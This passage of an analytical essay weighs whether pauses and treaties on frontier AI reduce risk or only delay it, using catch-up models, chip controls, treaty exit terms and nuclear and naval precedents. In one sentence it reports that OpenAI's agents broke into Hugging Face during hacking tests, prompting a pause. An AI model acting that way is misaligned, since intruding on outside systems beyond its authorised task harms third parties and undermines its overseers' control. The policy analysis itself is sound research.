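Most of this evidence is about catching up with existing systems, and it is much less useful for judging how many actors could build something more capable than anything that exists. Catching up is getting cheaper, while building more capable systems is getting more expensive. A 100-million-token attack on AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, though it did not get as far. On tasks that both models solved every time, the cost fell from $12.50 with Claude to $0.28 with DeepSeek. Epoch AI's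 *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. So more people can use last year's best capability, while fewer organisations can afford to compete at the frontier.

Like catch-up progress in algorithms, the channels above help people copy a superintelligence only after somebody has built one. Judging by the measured lags, others might then build their own within a year or so, if they were still able to. If a restriction stops everyone before that point, anyone who violates it would have to build the first superintelligence, which is harder than copying one.

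Existing models make it easier to build new ones, since developers use them to write code and run experiments. Epoch AI thinks this may widen the gap between leaders and followers, because the leaders have the best models and the most chips to run them. If a restriction stopped only the leaders' research, the advantage could pass to anyone who continued, using open-weight models that were released before the restriction and can't be recalled.

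### What happens to followers when leaders stop

People who favour restriction reply that followers depend on leaders. If the leaders stop, followers have no new methods to copy or outputs to train on, so they slow down too. Some evidence supports this. Every model at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index between 2023 and the end of 2025 came from the United States. Epoch AI observes that modern language models based on the transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from companies with a lot of compute. But followers also invent methods, as DeepSeek did when a shortage of compute pushed it to find more efficient ones.

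Published lags are not enough to determine how much followers would slow down if the leader stopped. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 distinguishes the backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level, from the forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. Almost all published lags are backward-looking. A follower six months behind a moving leader may take longer than six months to catch one that has stopped, because the leader's progress had been helping the follower advance.

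Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, turns this idea into a model. The follower's speed has two parts, its own research, *a*, and diffusion from the leader, *δG*, where *G* is the gap in capability and *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. When the leader halts, the gap shrinks and so does diffusion, until only the follower's own research is left. In the simplest version, in which *a* stays constant, a follower that starts with a gap *G*₀ catches up after

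*T* = ln(1 + *δG*₀ ÷ *a*) ÷ *δ* months.

Suppose a follower has stayed six months behind the leader, with a fifth of its progress coming from its own research and the rest from diffusion. If we measure capability in months of the leader's progress, then *G*₀ is 6, *a* is 0.2 and *δ* is 0.8 ÷ 6, or about 0.13. The formula gives a catch-up time of twelve months. The follower closes more than two-thirds of the gap in the first six. Without diffusion, catching up would take thirty months.

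Gan's full version lets compute grow and lets better models speed up research. In it, a rival six months behind a halted leader gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from diffusion and takes 12 months to catch up. Nobody has measured these numbers. Gan took the six and 12 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calculated the share of progress from diffusion that would make them consistent. The 81 per cent is therefore no evidence that followers would take a year. The share is also sensitive to the assumed lead. In the simple version, if catching up still takes 12 months, a four-month lead gives a share of 94 per cent and an eight-month lead gives 58 per cent.

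The model is more useful for showing which assumptions the reply depends on. In Gan's calibration, once the follower catches up, it has nobody to learn from, and its own research runs at only 13 per cent of the speed the leader's would at the same capability and date. The leader could cut the share of its compute that it uses for capability research from 50 per cent to just under 1 per cent and still stay ahead.

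The slowdown would not last if the follower kept buying chips. Gan assumes that growing compute doubles each country's research capacity every year. At that rate, a follower starting at 13 per cent would take about three years to do research as fast as the leader did when it stopped, at the same level of capability. If the follower had as much compute as the leader from the start, Gan calculates that it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of twelve. Whether followers would slow down too therefore depends largely on who has the chips.

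### Chips as a brake

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips, using lithography machines that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells. The United States has used this concentration against China. In October 2022, it imposed export controls on the most powerful AI chips and on chipmaking equipment (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, *Beyond DeepSeek*). Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two Chinese developers combined, MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai, which makes the GLM models). It doubts that copying, distillation and better algorithms can make up for a tenfold difference, though it says they may narrow the gap severalfold.

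In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, Muhammad Amir argues that chips don't give governments much leverage. Data, algorithms, compute and talent are all spread across the world economy, he says, so nobody can control AI as inspectors control nuclear material. His main example is that within a year of the tightened controls, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making advanced 7-nanometre chips for Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone. That shows that a determined state can get around part of a chip embargo, but supplying data centres that hold hundreds of thousands of AI processors is much harder than making phone chips. In April 2026 Epoch AI still described Chinese companies as short of chips.

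However, the controls have not kept Chinese models far behind. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, by Epoch AI's estimate. It scored 148 on the ECI, close to GPT-5's 150. Epoch AI's much more speculative estimate for GPT-5 is eleven times as many operations. This would be expected if chips mainly limit who can go first. A follower with a tenth of the leaders' compute can reach last year's frontier, but it has not yet overtaken them.

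How long a restriction would delay dangerous AI depends on the supply of chips to those outside it. Epoch AI thinks the gap between American and Chinese AI is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, but is less sure about the longer run, when Chinese factories may catch up and companies may smuggle chips or rent them abroad. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a country outside a treaty that acquires enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit. There might be little warning, since the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, and the fastest planned one-gigawatt centre is due to take twelve.

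A treaty that covered the chip factories and tracked the chips they made would slow the spread more than export controls, because it would also stop leading developers from providing new methods and model outputs for others to copy. But it would still become less effective as better algorithms reduced the number of chips a smuggler needs.

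## How long restrictions on AI last

The number of actors who could build a dangerous system matters most once restrictions no longer stop them. According to premise 3 of the argument, restrictions eventually lapse. How much danger this leaves depends on how quickly they lapse and whether they get easier or harder to undo over time.

Suppose that building a dangerous system carries a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe, whenever it happens, and that somebody builds one as soon as the restriction lapses. Suppose also that the restriction has a 5 per cent chance of lapsing each year it is in force. The chance that it lapses within 20 years is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent, so the risk of catastrophe over that period is 0.64 × 30 per cent, or about 19 per cent. In the long run a lapse is certain and the risk is the full 30 per cent. The restriction only delays the danger, by 20 years on average,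 as the objection predicts.

Now let the lapse rate start at 5 per cent a year and halve every ten years. The chance that the restriction ever lapses is

1 − e^(−*h*τ ÷ ln 2),

where *h* is the starting rate and τ is the number of years the rate takes to halve. The expression *h*τ ÷ ln 2 adds up the lapse rates of all future years. Here it comes to 0.72, which gives a 51 per cent chance of ever lapsing and a long-run risk of about 15 per cent. The risk has halved, although nobody has learned anything about alignment and building is as dangerous as it ever was. The strong conclusion, that delay does not reduce the total risk at all, therefore fails if restrictions become durable fast enough.

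| Starting lapse rate | How it changes | Chance of ever lapsing | Long-run risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | stays constant | 100% | 30% |
| 5% a year | halves every 20 years | 76% | 23% |
| 5% a year | halves every 10 years | 51% | 15% |
| 20% a year | halves every 10 years | 94% | 28% |

A restriction that starts out fragile gains little from growing stronger later. If its chance of lapsing starts at 20 per cent a year, it has a 76 per cent chance of lapsing in its first decade, before most of the improvement arrives.

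The lapse rate also has to keep falling. If it halves every ten years but never drops below 1 per cent, the chance of a lapse within a century is about 74 per cent, and over an unlimited period a lapse is again certain. If the rate instead doubles every ten years, the chance of a lapse in the first 20 years is about 27 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for a constant rate. Nobody has measured a lapse rate for restrictions on frontier AI, because so few have existed and most of those were brief.

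### Company pauses in 2026

AI companies imposed the halts of 2026 themselves. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks. OpenAI wrote in its September post *Path to Astra* that it also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Six days later it began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

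In late September OpenAI again halted work on its most capable models, this time stopping training, testing and tool use. The Associated Press reported that it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. That condition makes the halt closer to a moratorium than to a pause, except that OpenAI alone judges when it is met.

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that under the new policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change removed the restriction in close races, when companies have the strongest reasons to neglect safety.

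Nine months later Anthropic delayed a training run anyway, moving the start of pre-training for its next flagship model back at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that no safety incident prompted the decision. Amodei said that Anthropic needed the time to improve the model's security and alignment, and would wait longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Smaller research projects continued, and he expected them to make up some of the lost time.

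Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders can't check this, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the day training starts. The newsletter still holds that something was delayed, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Meanwhile, the company released two new models on 9 November.

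Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that a six-week delay to one training run set dangerous AI back by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continued. The estimate comes from a model of AI progress by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where he works, and he thinks the figure is slightly too low.

By the same model, a shorter restriction can have more effect if it applies repeatedly. Anthropic is also experimenting with a rule that, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, its researchers may not use that model to make future models more capable. Lifland expects that if Anthropic followed this rule while AI was taking over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei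 wants the law to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days at every frontier company. Lifland estimates that this would delay the two milestones by about two months and 3.5 to 5 months respectively, generously assuming that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. He describes these figures as highly uncertain.

### Proposals for years of delay

Longer delays exist only as proposals. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided developers use it to advance alignment. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so nobody could have used the time well. He compares studying the alignment of those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria,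 and writes that researchers can learn far more from current models.

Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would first give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and governments would help where competition law or other rules stand in the way. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. Amodei calls this "pacing" and says it does not mean halting training.

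Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes companies can build it safely. He also thinks the odds in building AI depend on how carefully developers work and how well societies govern them, unlike the fixed odds of a dice roll. On that view, the constant 30 per cent in the arithmetic above would be a mistake. But most of the improvement he describes would come from better training, safeguards and tests, and much of that would count as progress in alignment.

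The blogger thezvi notes that the worry about authoritarian states applies to a pause by Anthropic or the United States alone. He asks Amodei whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined. If Amodei would still object, his case rests on the benefits of AI and his confidence that companies can build it safely. Thezvi finds no argument for that confidence in Amodei's essay.

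Lifland thinks a slowdown of a year or two is far too short. He argues that making the risk very small would take many years, because nobody is close to knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI systems helping in the research. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks the United States would probably need an international agreement. He thinks it should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without falling behind. On this plan, even a short pause that lapsed would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of a durable agreement.

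The AI Futures Project's preferred agreement is Plan A. As Gan summarises it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause frontier development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only in audited facilities.

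In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a ten-year pause in which factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make "inference-only" chips instead. Two of the researchers, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained the idea in an interview with Nautilus, a science magazine. Inference-only chips run existing models efficiently but lack the operations that training needs, and manufacturers could also restrict them to approved models. People could keep using the AI they have, so they would give up less during the pause, which might make it easier to sustain.

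Governments would still have to deal with the training chips that already exist. Fithian thinks governments could find most of these chips through sales and tax records, since companies claim large deductions for such expensive equipment. They could then check that the owners were not using the chips for training. He estimates that training GPT-6 Astra took more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, which would be hard to hide. But he concedes that the verification tools are in development. The plan also assumes that the United States and China both want to pause if each can confirm that the other is doing so. Holliday says this political willingness may be the hardest part.

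Other proposals have no end date. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would keep its limits until members decide conditions have changed enough to lift them, and in 2023 Yudkowsky called for an indefinite moratorium. Hours after Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a different kind of proposal, which UA.News describes as flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become.

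| Length | Restriction | Who adopted or proposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | Halt to part of reinforcement learning | OpenAI |
| At least six weeks | Delay to one pre-training run | Anthropic |
| 60 to 90 days for each model | Wait before using a new model to improve the next | Amodei |
| One or two years | Slower progress at the frontier | Amodei |
| Five years | Verified pause from 2035 to 2040 | AI Futures Project |
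| Ten years | Switch to inference-only chips | Fithian, Holliday and colleagues |
| No fixed end | Worldwide halt to frontier training | Scher and colleagues, Yudkowsky |

Under premise 4, none of the fixed lengths in this table changes the long-run risk by itself. If everyone restarts in 2040 and building AI is as dangerous then as in 2035, Plan A has delayed the danger by five years. A pause can also lapse before its end date. If the chance of lapsing is 5 per cent a year, a five-year pause has a 77 per cent chance of running its full term, and a ten-year pause has a 60 per cent chance.

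### Why an agreement may weaken with age

Gan gives a reason to expect lapse rates to rise. He imagines two countries, one six months ahead of the other, that agree to pause capability research for 36 months while continuing safety research. Both keep acquiring chips, so their computing power doubles every six months and the speed at which they could do research doubles every year.

If the leader and the follower both comply, the gap in capability stays the same during the pause. But a follower that starts cheating later has more chips to cheat with. It would need 12 months to catch up with the halted leader if it cheated from the start, but only 5.7 months if it complied for two years first. The leader has that catch-up time to notice and respond before the follower overtakes it.

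Monitoring has to catch cheating often enough that a country expects to do no better by cheating than by complying. Gan gives each outcome a value that combines a country's chance of survival, its share of control over the future, and its costs. Mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country and an open race is worth 1.0. If one country secretly advances and succeeds, it gets 3.2 and the country that waits gets 0.6. A country that discovers the cheating in time would therefore rather restart its own programme than keep waiting, which leaves the cheating country in a race worth 1.0. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of discovery reaches about 32 per cent, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5.

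To keep that chance at 32 per cent as the time for discovery shrinks, monitors must be able to detect cheating at a rate of at least 0.383 ÷ *w* findings a month, where *w* is the number of months the leader has to respond. Monitoring reduces the value of restraint to each country by 27 times that rate. Before that reduction, restraint is worth only 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept a rate above 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.056 findings a month. The required rate passes that limit when *w* falls to 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause.

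| Month of the pause | Months a secret advance needs to catch up | Findings per month needed to deter it | Value of restraint after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

By month 24, monitors could still deter cheating, but both countries would do better in an open race, which is worth 1.0, than under an agreement they had to pay to monitor. Gan calls this effect the agreement's clock.

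The countries can extend the agreement by committing the follower to as much safety research as the leader does, and verifying it. In Gan's model, this lowers the risk of catastrophe under a full 36-month pause by about a third. Applying that reduction to the values above makes restraint worth more, and cooperation then holds until month 25.5. This gain would disappear if the safety research yielded nothing.

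Halving the cost of monitoring would sustain cooperation through month 31.8. At that point the scheduled restart is so close that a country that cheated could not catch up before it, so Gan's calculation no longer applies, but the agreement does not break down. If the cost doubled instead, the countries would never sign.

These dates come from an example, and Gan says explicitly that they do not predict how long a treaty would last. No evidence supports the values he assigns to survival and control, and the dates are sensitive to them. He also runs the model with the much higher risks of the scenario it is based on, in which full-speed development carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A race is then so dangerous that the leader would at first rather keep waiting than restart development, so its threat to restart deters nobody. Cooperation works only from month 6.1, when safety research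 has made a race more survivable, until month 10.4. With a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, cooperation ends almost at once.

Other assumptions make the dates later than they might be. Gan lets the leader restart the moment it discovers cheating. If restarting took two months, cooperation would end at month 10.9. He also assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If that time also shrank as computing power grew, cooperation could end at month 12.4. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader could catch up so quickly that, at the original cost of monitoring, no agreement would be possible.

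The other side's most doubtful assumption is that a country loses its position as soon as a rival passes the frozen frontier. In Gan's own example, a follower that cheats from the first day passes a leader that waits out all 36 months, but the leader then restarts and still reaches the most advanced level first, in month 39.6. If finishing first is what matters, cheating would gain the follower little, and the agreement would be more stable than it looks from the dates.

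Even while cooperation holds, monitoring in this model is a weak safeguard. A 32 per cent chance of discovery is enough to deter a government that calculates as Gan assumes, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. To cut that to 10 per cent at the start of the pause, monitors would need about 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what either country would pay for.

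The time to respond shrinks only because computing power keeps growing. If computing power doubled every three months, cooperation would end at month 10.9. This makes the proposal for inference-only chips more attractive than its length alone suggests. Under it, new chips would add little to either country's ability to train a model in secret, and the stock of older chips would shrink as they wore out. Plan A's five years are more than three times as long as Gan's 18.9 months, so Plan A's success may depend on what the two countries do about new chips during the pause.

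### Exit terms in treaties

A restriction can also end openly, under its own terms. Finke compared the exit terms of eight existing international agreements, counting the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer and its Montreal Protocol as one.

| Agreement | Duration | How a member can leave |
|---|---|---|
| START, on nuclear arsenals | 15 years, with five-year extensions | Extraordinary events, six months' notice |
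| Washington Naval Treaty | About 14 years at least | Any reason, two years' notice |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 25 years at first | Extraordinary events, with notice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Unlimited | Extraordinary events, 12 months' notice |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Unlimited | Extraordinary events |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Unlimited | Extraordinary events, three months' notice |
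| Paris Agreement, on climate | No end date | One year's notice, after the first three years |
| Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol, on ozone | No end date | One year's notice, after the first four years |

Finke found that none of the eight treaties defines when its purpose has been achieved and it can end. Their exit terms mostly deal with members who want to leave early. Members have used those terms in four of the treaties: the naval, non-proliferation, missile and climate agreements. One member's notice ended the naval treaty for everyone.

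An AI agreement would also need terms for ending once it has succeeded, because most people who propose one expect development to resume. Finke judges possible conditions for ending it by how accurately they track the danger, how easily members can verify them, how much sovereignty they leave to states, and whether they have worked before. A fixed time limit is easy to verify and has good precedents, but it is a poor guide to whether AI has become safe. Developers who expect the restrictions to expire can also spend the last years preparing to race. If the restrictions instead ended after a long period without AI accidents, anyone who wanted to keep them could cause an accident on purpose. Such a period is also weak evidence of safety, because the good behavior of weaker systems under the restrictions might not carry over to stronger ones.

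Progress in preparedness, by which Finke means both safety research and society's ability to cope, would track the danger best, but it is hard to decide who should judge that progress. States might not accept the verdict of an expert council that weighs mass unemployment against extinction differently than they do.

If alignment research makes no progress, how long a restriction lasts depends largely on the conditions for lifting it. Scher and colleagues would require, among other things, an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work. Without such methods, that consensus would never form, and their treaty could end only by withdrawal, repeal or evasion. If members instead accepted greater resilience as sufficient, they could lift a restriction deliberately without anyone having solved alignment.

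Finke recommends an agreement that runs for five years. During that time a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. These conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Any member could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, roughly how long the fastest frontier data centre took to build. That is less notice than 72 per cent of the agreements in a sample of 86 required.

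The short notice protects members against a country outside the agreement that suddenly acquires enough chips to compete. It also makes the agreement easier to abandon, and Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. Open withdrawal is less destabilising than secret cheating because the other members learn of it before the limits stop applying. But the restriction may still collapse, because the remaining members would have little reason to hold back once a serious rival had left.

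### Making continuation the default

Finke's five-year agreement is a pause, since it ends unless members agree on something else. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who studies catastrophic risks, prefers a moratorium. In an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin in July 2026, he argued that development should resume only if society decides there is a compelling case for it. He thinks humanity has not shown that creating superintelligence would be safe, or that anyone would have the legitimacy to do it.

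Whether a restriction survives a review can depend heavily on what happens by default if the parties disagree. Suppose two countries review an agreement to restrict AI, and each independently has a 70 per cent chance of wanting to continue. The restriction has a 49 per cent chance of surviving (0.7 × 0.7) if it ends unless both renew it, but a 91 per cent chance (1 − 0.3 × 0.3) if it continues unless both agree to lift it.

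A right to withdraw reduces this advantage. If every country that wanted to end the moratorium left, it would also survive only 49 per cent of the time. If half of them left and the rest stayed to avoid the blame, it would survive 70 per cent of the time. A moratorium therefore lasts longer than a pause only to the extent that governments find it harder to leave an agreement than to let one expire.

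Ord thinks leaving might get harder if people come to regard the ban as normal, or if investors stop funding companies that are betting on its end. He also thinks that discussions of AI underrate changes in moral norms. Around 1900, he says, many intellectuals assumed that people would breed genetically superior humans once they knew how. Scientists have since gained much of that ability, but almost nobody uses it, even though there aren't inspectors in every laboratory. If work on superintelligence acquired a similar stigma, fewer people would want to do it, and the lapse rate could fall, as in the more optimistic rows of the arithmetic.

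But Ord also warns that a moratorium could backfire by provoking a backlash, or by leaving many companies just below the permitted limit with growing stocks of chips, ready to race as soon as it ended. The stigma against human genetic engineering has not faced commercial pressure on the scale that AI restrictions would. The largest AI companies have investors and staff whose fortunes depend on further progress, and a moratorium would have to survive their lobbying in its first years, when lapse rates matter most.

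To deal with the growing stocks of chips, Ord suggests extending the restriction to the handful of companies that make essential chipmaking equipment. That would leave existing chips in place, so he also draws on a Cold War precedent. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to reduce their nuclear bomber fleets, crews sawed the aircraft in half and left the pieces where the other side's spy planes could see them. The United States and China could similarly destroy matching quantities of AI chips. This would be expensive, but it would give each country more time to respond to cheating and leave developers with fewer chips if the moratorium lapsed.

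## What earlier restrictions on dangerous technologies achieved

Restrictions on frontier AI are too recent to show whether such rules usually lapse, or how much danger remains when they do. Governments have restricted other dangerous technologies for much longer, and a few have restricted one kind of AI, facial recognition. In each case it matters how long the restriction held, what changed in the meantime, and whether the danger had fallen by the time it ended, or by today if it is still in force.

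| Restriction | Period | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Since 1970 | Members made it indefinite in 1995 |
| Washington Naval Treaty | 1922 to 1936 | Japan gave notice |
| Limits in the Iran nuclear deal | 2016 to 2019 | The United States withdrew, then Iran exceeded them |
| US funding pause on gain-of-function research | 2014 to 2017 | Case-by-case review replaced it |
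| California's moratorium on facial recognition in police body cameras | 2020 to 2022 | It expired |
| Virginia's limits on local police use of facial recognition | 2021 to 2022 | Legislators replaced them with looser rules |
| New Orleans' ban on facial recognition | 2020 to 2022 | The city council reversed it |
| Amazon's moratorium on police use of its facial recognition | From 2020 | Amazon extended it with no end date |

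### Nuclear weapons

In early 1963, four countries had nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. That March, President Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 (*The President's News Conference*, 1963). He thought a president in the 1970s might face as many as 25. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) counts nine nuclear-armed countries.

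Kennedy was defending negotiations for a ban on nuclear tests, and gave those numbers as the likely result if the negotiations failed. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a partial test ban that August. He could therefore have been right about the danger even though few countries have nuclear weapons today.

Few states have nuclear weapons, but not because the technology stayed out of reach. More than 30 states have explored building them, and *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that dozens now have the money, science and engineering to do it. The ability to build nuclear weapons spread much as premise 2 would lead us to expect, but most of the states that acquired it did not build any.

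The main restriction on nuclear weapons is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. More than 190 countries have joined, and only North Korea has left. No country has produced a nuclear weapon while subject to the treaty and its inspections.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) originally had a 25-year term, and in 1995 its members had to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. Kimball and Rydell (2020), in *The NPT in 1995*, describe how this nearly became a serious dispute. Many countries without nuclear weapons were disappointed by slow progress on disarmament and feared that a permanent treaty would let the nuclear powers keep their arsenals forever. Indonesia and South Africa proposed linking an indefinite extension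 to tougher regular reviews and a list of disarmament goals. Arab states also obtained a resolution supporting a Middle East free of nuclear weapons. With those concessions, indefinite extension had such a clear majority that the conference did not need to vote.

The default also helped. Thomas Graham, then general counsel of the US arms control agency, argued before the conference that the treaty would continue if members failed to agree, so it could end only if they chose to end it. A fixed term would have been riskier. One expert in the PIR Center's *Experts on the NPT Indefinite Extension* (2025) calls that option a "death sentence", because the treaty would have expired after 10 or 25 years.

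Inspections also became stricter after they failed. In 1991, after the Gulf War, investigators found that Iraq, a treaty member, had a complete weapon design and, by CSIS's account, about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. The IAEA counts 25 kilograms as enough for a bomb. Until then, inspectors had mostly checked the sites that governments declared. The agency then committed to looking for undeclared sites, and 133 countries had accepted its stronger inspection agreement by the time CSIS wrote. Inspectors still largely missed a Syrian reactor that Israel bombed in 2007.

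Sceptics give the treaty little credit for this. They think states joined because they didn't want nuclear weapons anyway. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* cites 13 statistical studies, of which six found less proliferation among members and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. The most careful study, by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, compared members with non-members that had been about equally likely to join. It estimated that a non-member had a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons each year, and a member 1.14 per cent. If those rates stayed constant, the chance of starting a weapons programme within 25 years would be 82 per cent for a non-member and 25 per cent for a member.

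That is a very large effect, but the comparison can't settle whether the treaty caused it. A government that secretly wants a bomb has good reason to look like one that doesn't, so the matching may have paired countries with quite different intentions. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that such a hidden difference would have to be quite large to reverse their result. CSIS concludes that the treaty probably did restrain some states, and at least made cheating harder to hide and easier to stop.

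Restrictions have not ended the danger from existing nuclear weapons. SIPRI estimates that the nine nuclear states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026, with 2,100 to 2,200 of them on high alert. The total has fallen since the Cold War as Russia and the United States dismantled old warheads, but SIPRI expects it to start rising. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that the stockpile available for use has already grown by roughly 130 warheads in a year. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. In May, the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document.

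Efforts to limit the number of nuclear states had some success, but the same degree of success would not be good enough for superintelligence. China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea joined the first four nuclear states between 1964 and 2006. If each new state had been capable of killing everyone, even one would have been too many. At a rate of five in 43 years, the chance that no new state builds a weapon for 20 years is about 10 per cent. No new state has tested one since North Korea did in 2006, which gives some reason to think the rate has fallen, though a 20-year gap is not especially improbable even at the earlier rate.

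### Warships between the wars

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 held for almost 15 years and then collapsed. Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy agreed to stop building battleships for a time, scrap many existing ones, and keep their fleets within fixed ratios. The ratio for the three largest navies, those of Britain, the United States and Japan, was 5:5:3.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 interrupted a naval arms race. Before the treaty, according to a U.S. Naval Institute article, Japan's parliament had voted for a fleet of eight battleships and eight battlecruisers, and Congress had approved the largest naval expansion in American history. After the treaty, the signatories scrapped ships as they had promised and cut their naval budgets.

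Meanwhile, their navies worked on what the limits still allowed. Somogyi and Blanton (2022), in *The Washington Naval Treaty*, explain that each country could add few battleships but had a separate, mostly unused allowance for aircraft carriers. The treaty let each signatory convert two unfinished or existing battleship hulls into carriers. The United States converted *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, and Japan converted *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Navies spent the next two decades learning how to use carriers, which became central to the war in the Pacific. They also competed in building cruisers until a second treaty, signed in London in 1930, limited those too.

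That second agreement damaged its supporters in Japan. Admiral Kanji Katō and his allies thought Japan needed a fleet at least 70 per cent as strong as America's, and treated anything less as a humiliation. Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi had to call on the emperor to get the treaty approved. Six weeks later a gunman shot Hamaguchi, who eventually died of his wounds. Katō's faction gradually drove the treaty's supporters out of influential positions in the navy. By 1934 Japan had invaded Manchuria and left the League of Nations, and it wanted full equality with Britain and the United States.

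Japan gave notice in December 1934, so both naval treaties would end on 31 December 1936, Time magazine reported. This alarmed few people in the other capitals. American and British leaders expected to win any race, and governments that had once cut naval spending to save money now saw shipbuilding as a way out of the Depression. In 1936 Britain's naval minister asked Parliament for $51.5 million on top of a budget of $345 million, which Time described as the start of a "gigantic world naval race".

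Japan then laid down two 25,000-ton carriers designed without regard to the old limits. Italy built battleships larger than the treaties had allowed, and France followed. In 1938 Congress authorised another carrier, and the US Navy sped up work on a new class of 30,000-ton carriers. Some of this may have been competition that the treaties had restrained, but much of the building started earlier. In 1934, while the limits still applied, Congress had approved more than a hundred ships and a thousand aircraft. Once war began, the United States would have built an enormous fleet with or without a treaty, so the wartime totals are weak evidence of how much construction the treaty had held back.

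The danger was greater in 1936 than in 1922. Historians generally credit the treaty with more than a decade of lower spending and better relations, but the delay did nothing to prevent the most important change, which was in who controlled Japan. Premise 4 assumes that delaying a danger does not make it worse, and that would have been too optimistic here.

### The Iran nuclear deal

A central objection to the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers was that restriction only buys time. Before the deal, American officials estimated that Iran could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in two to three months. The deal aimed to keep this interval, called breakout time, to at least a year. Turning the uranium into a usable weapon would take more time.

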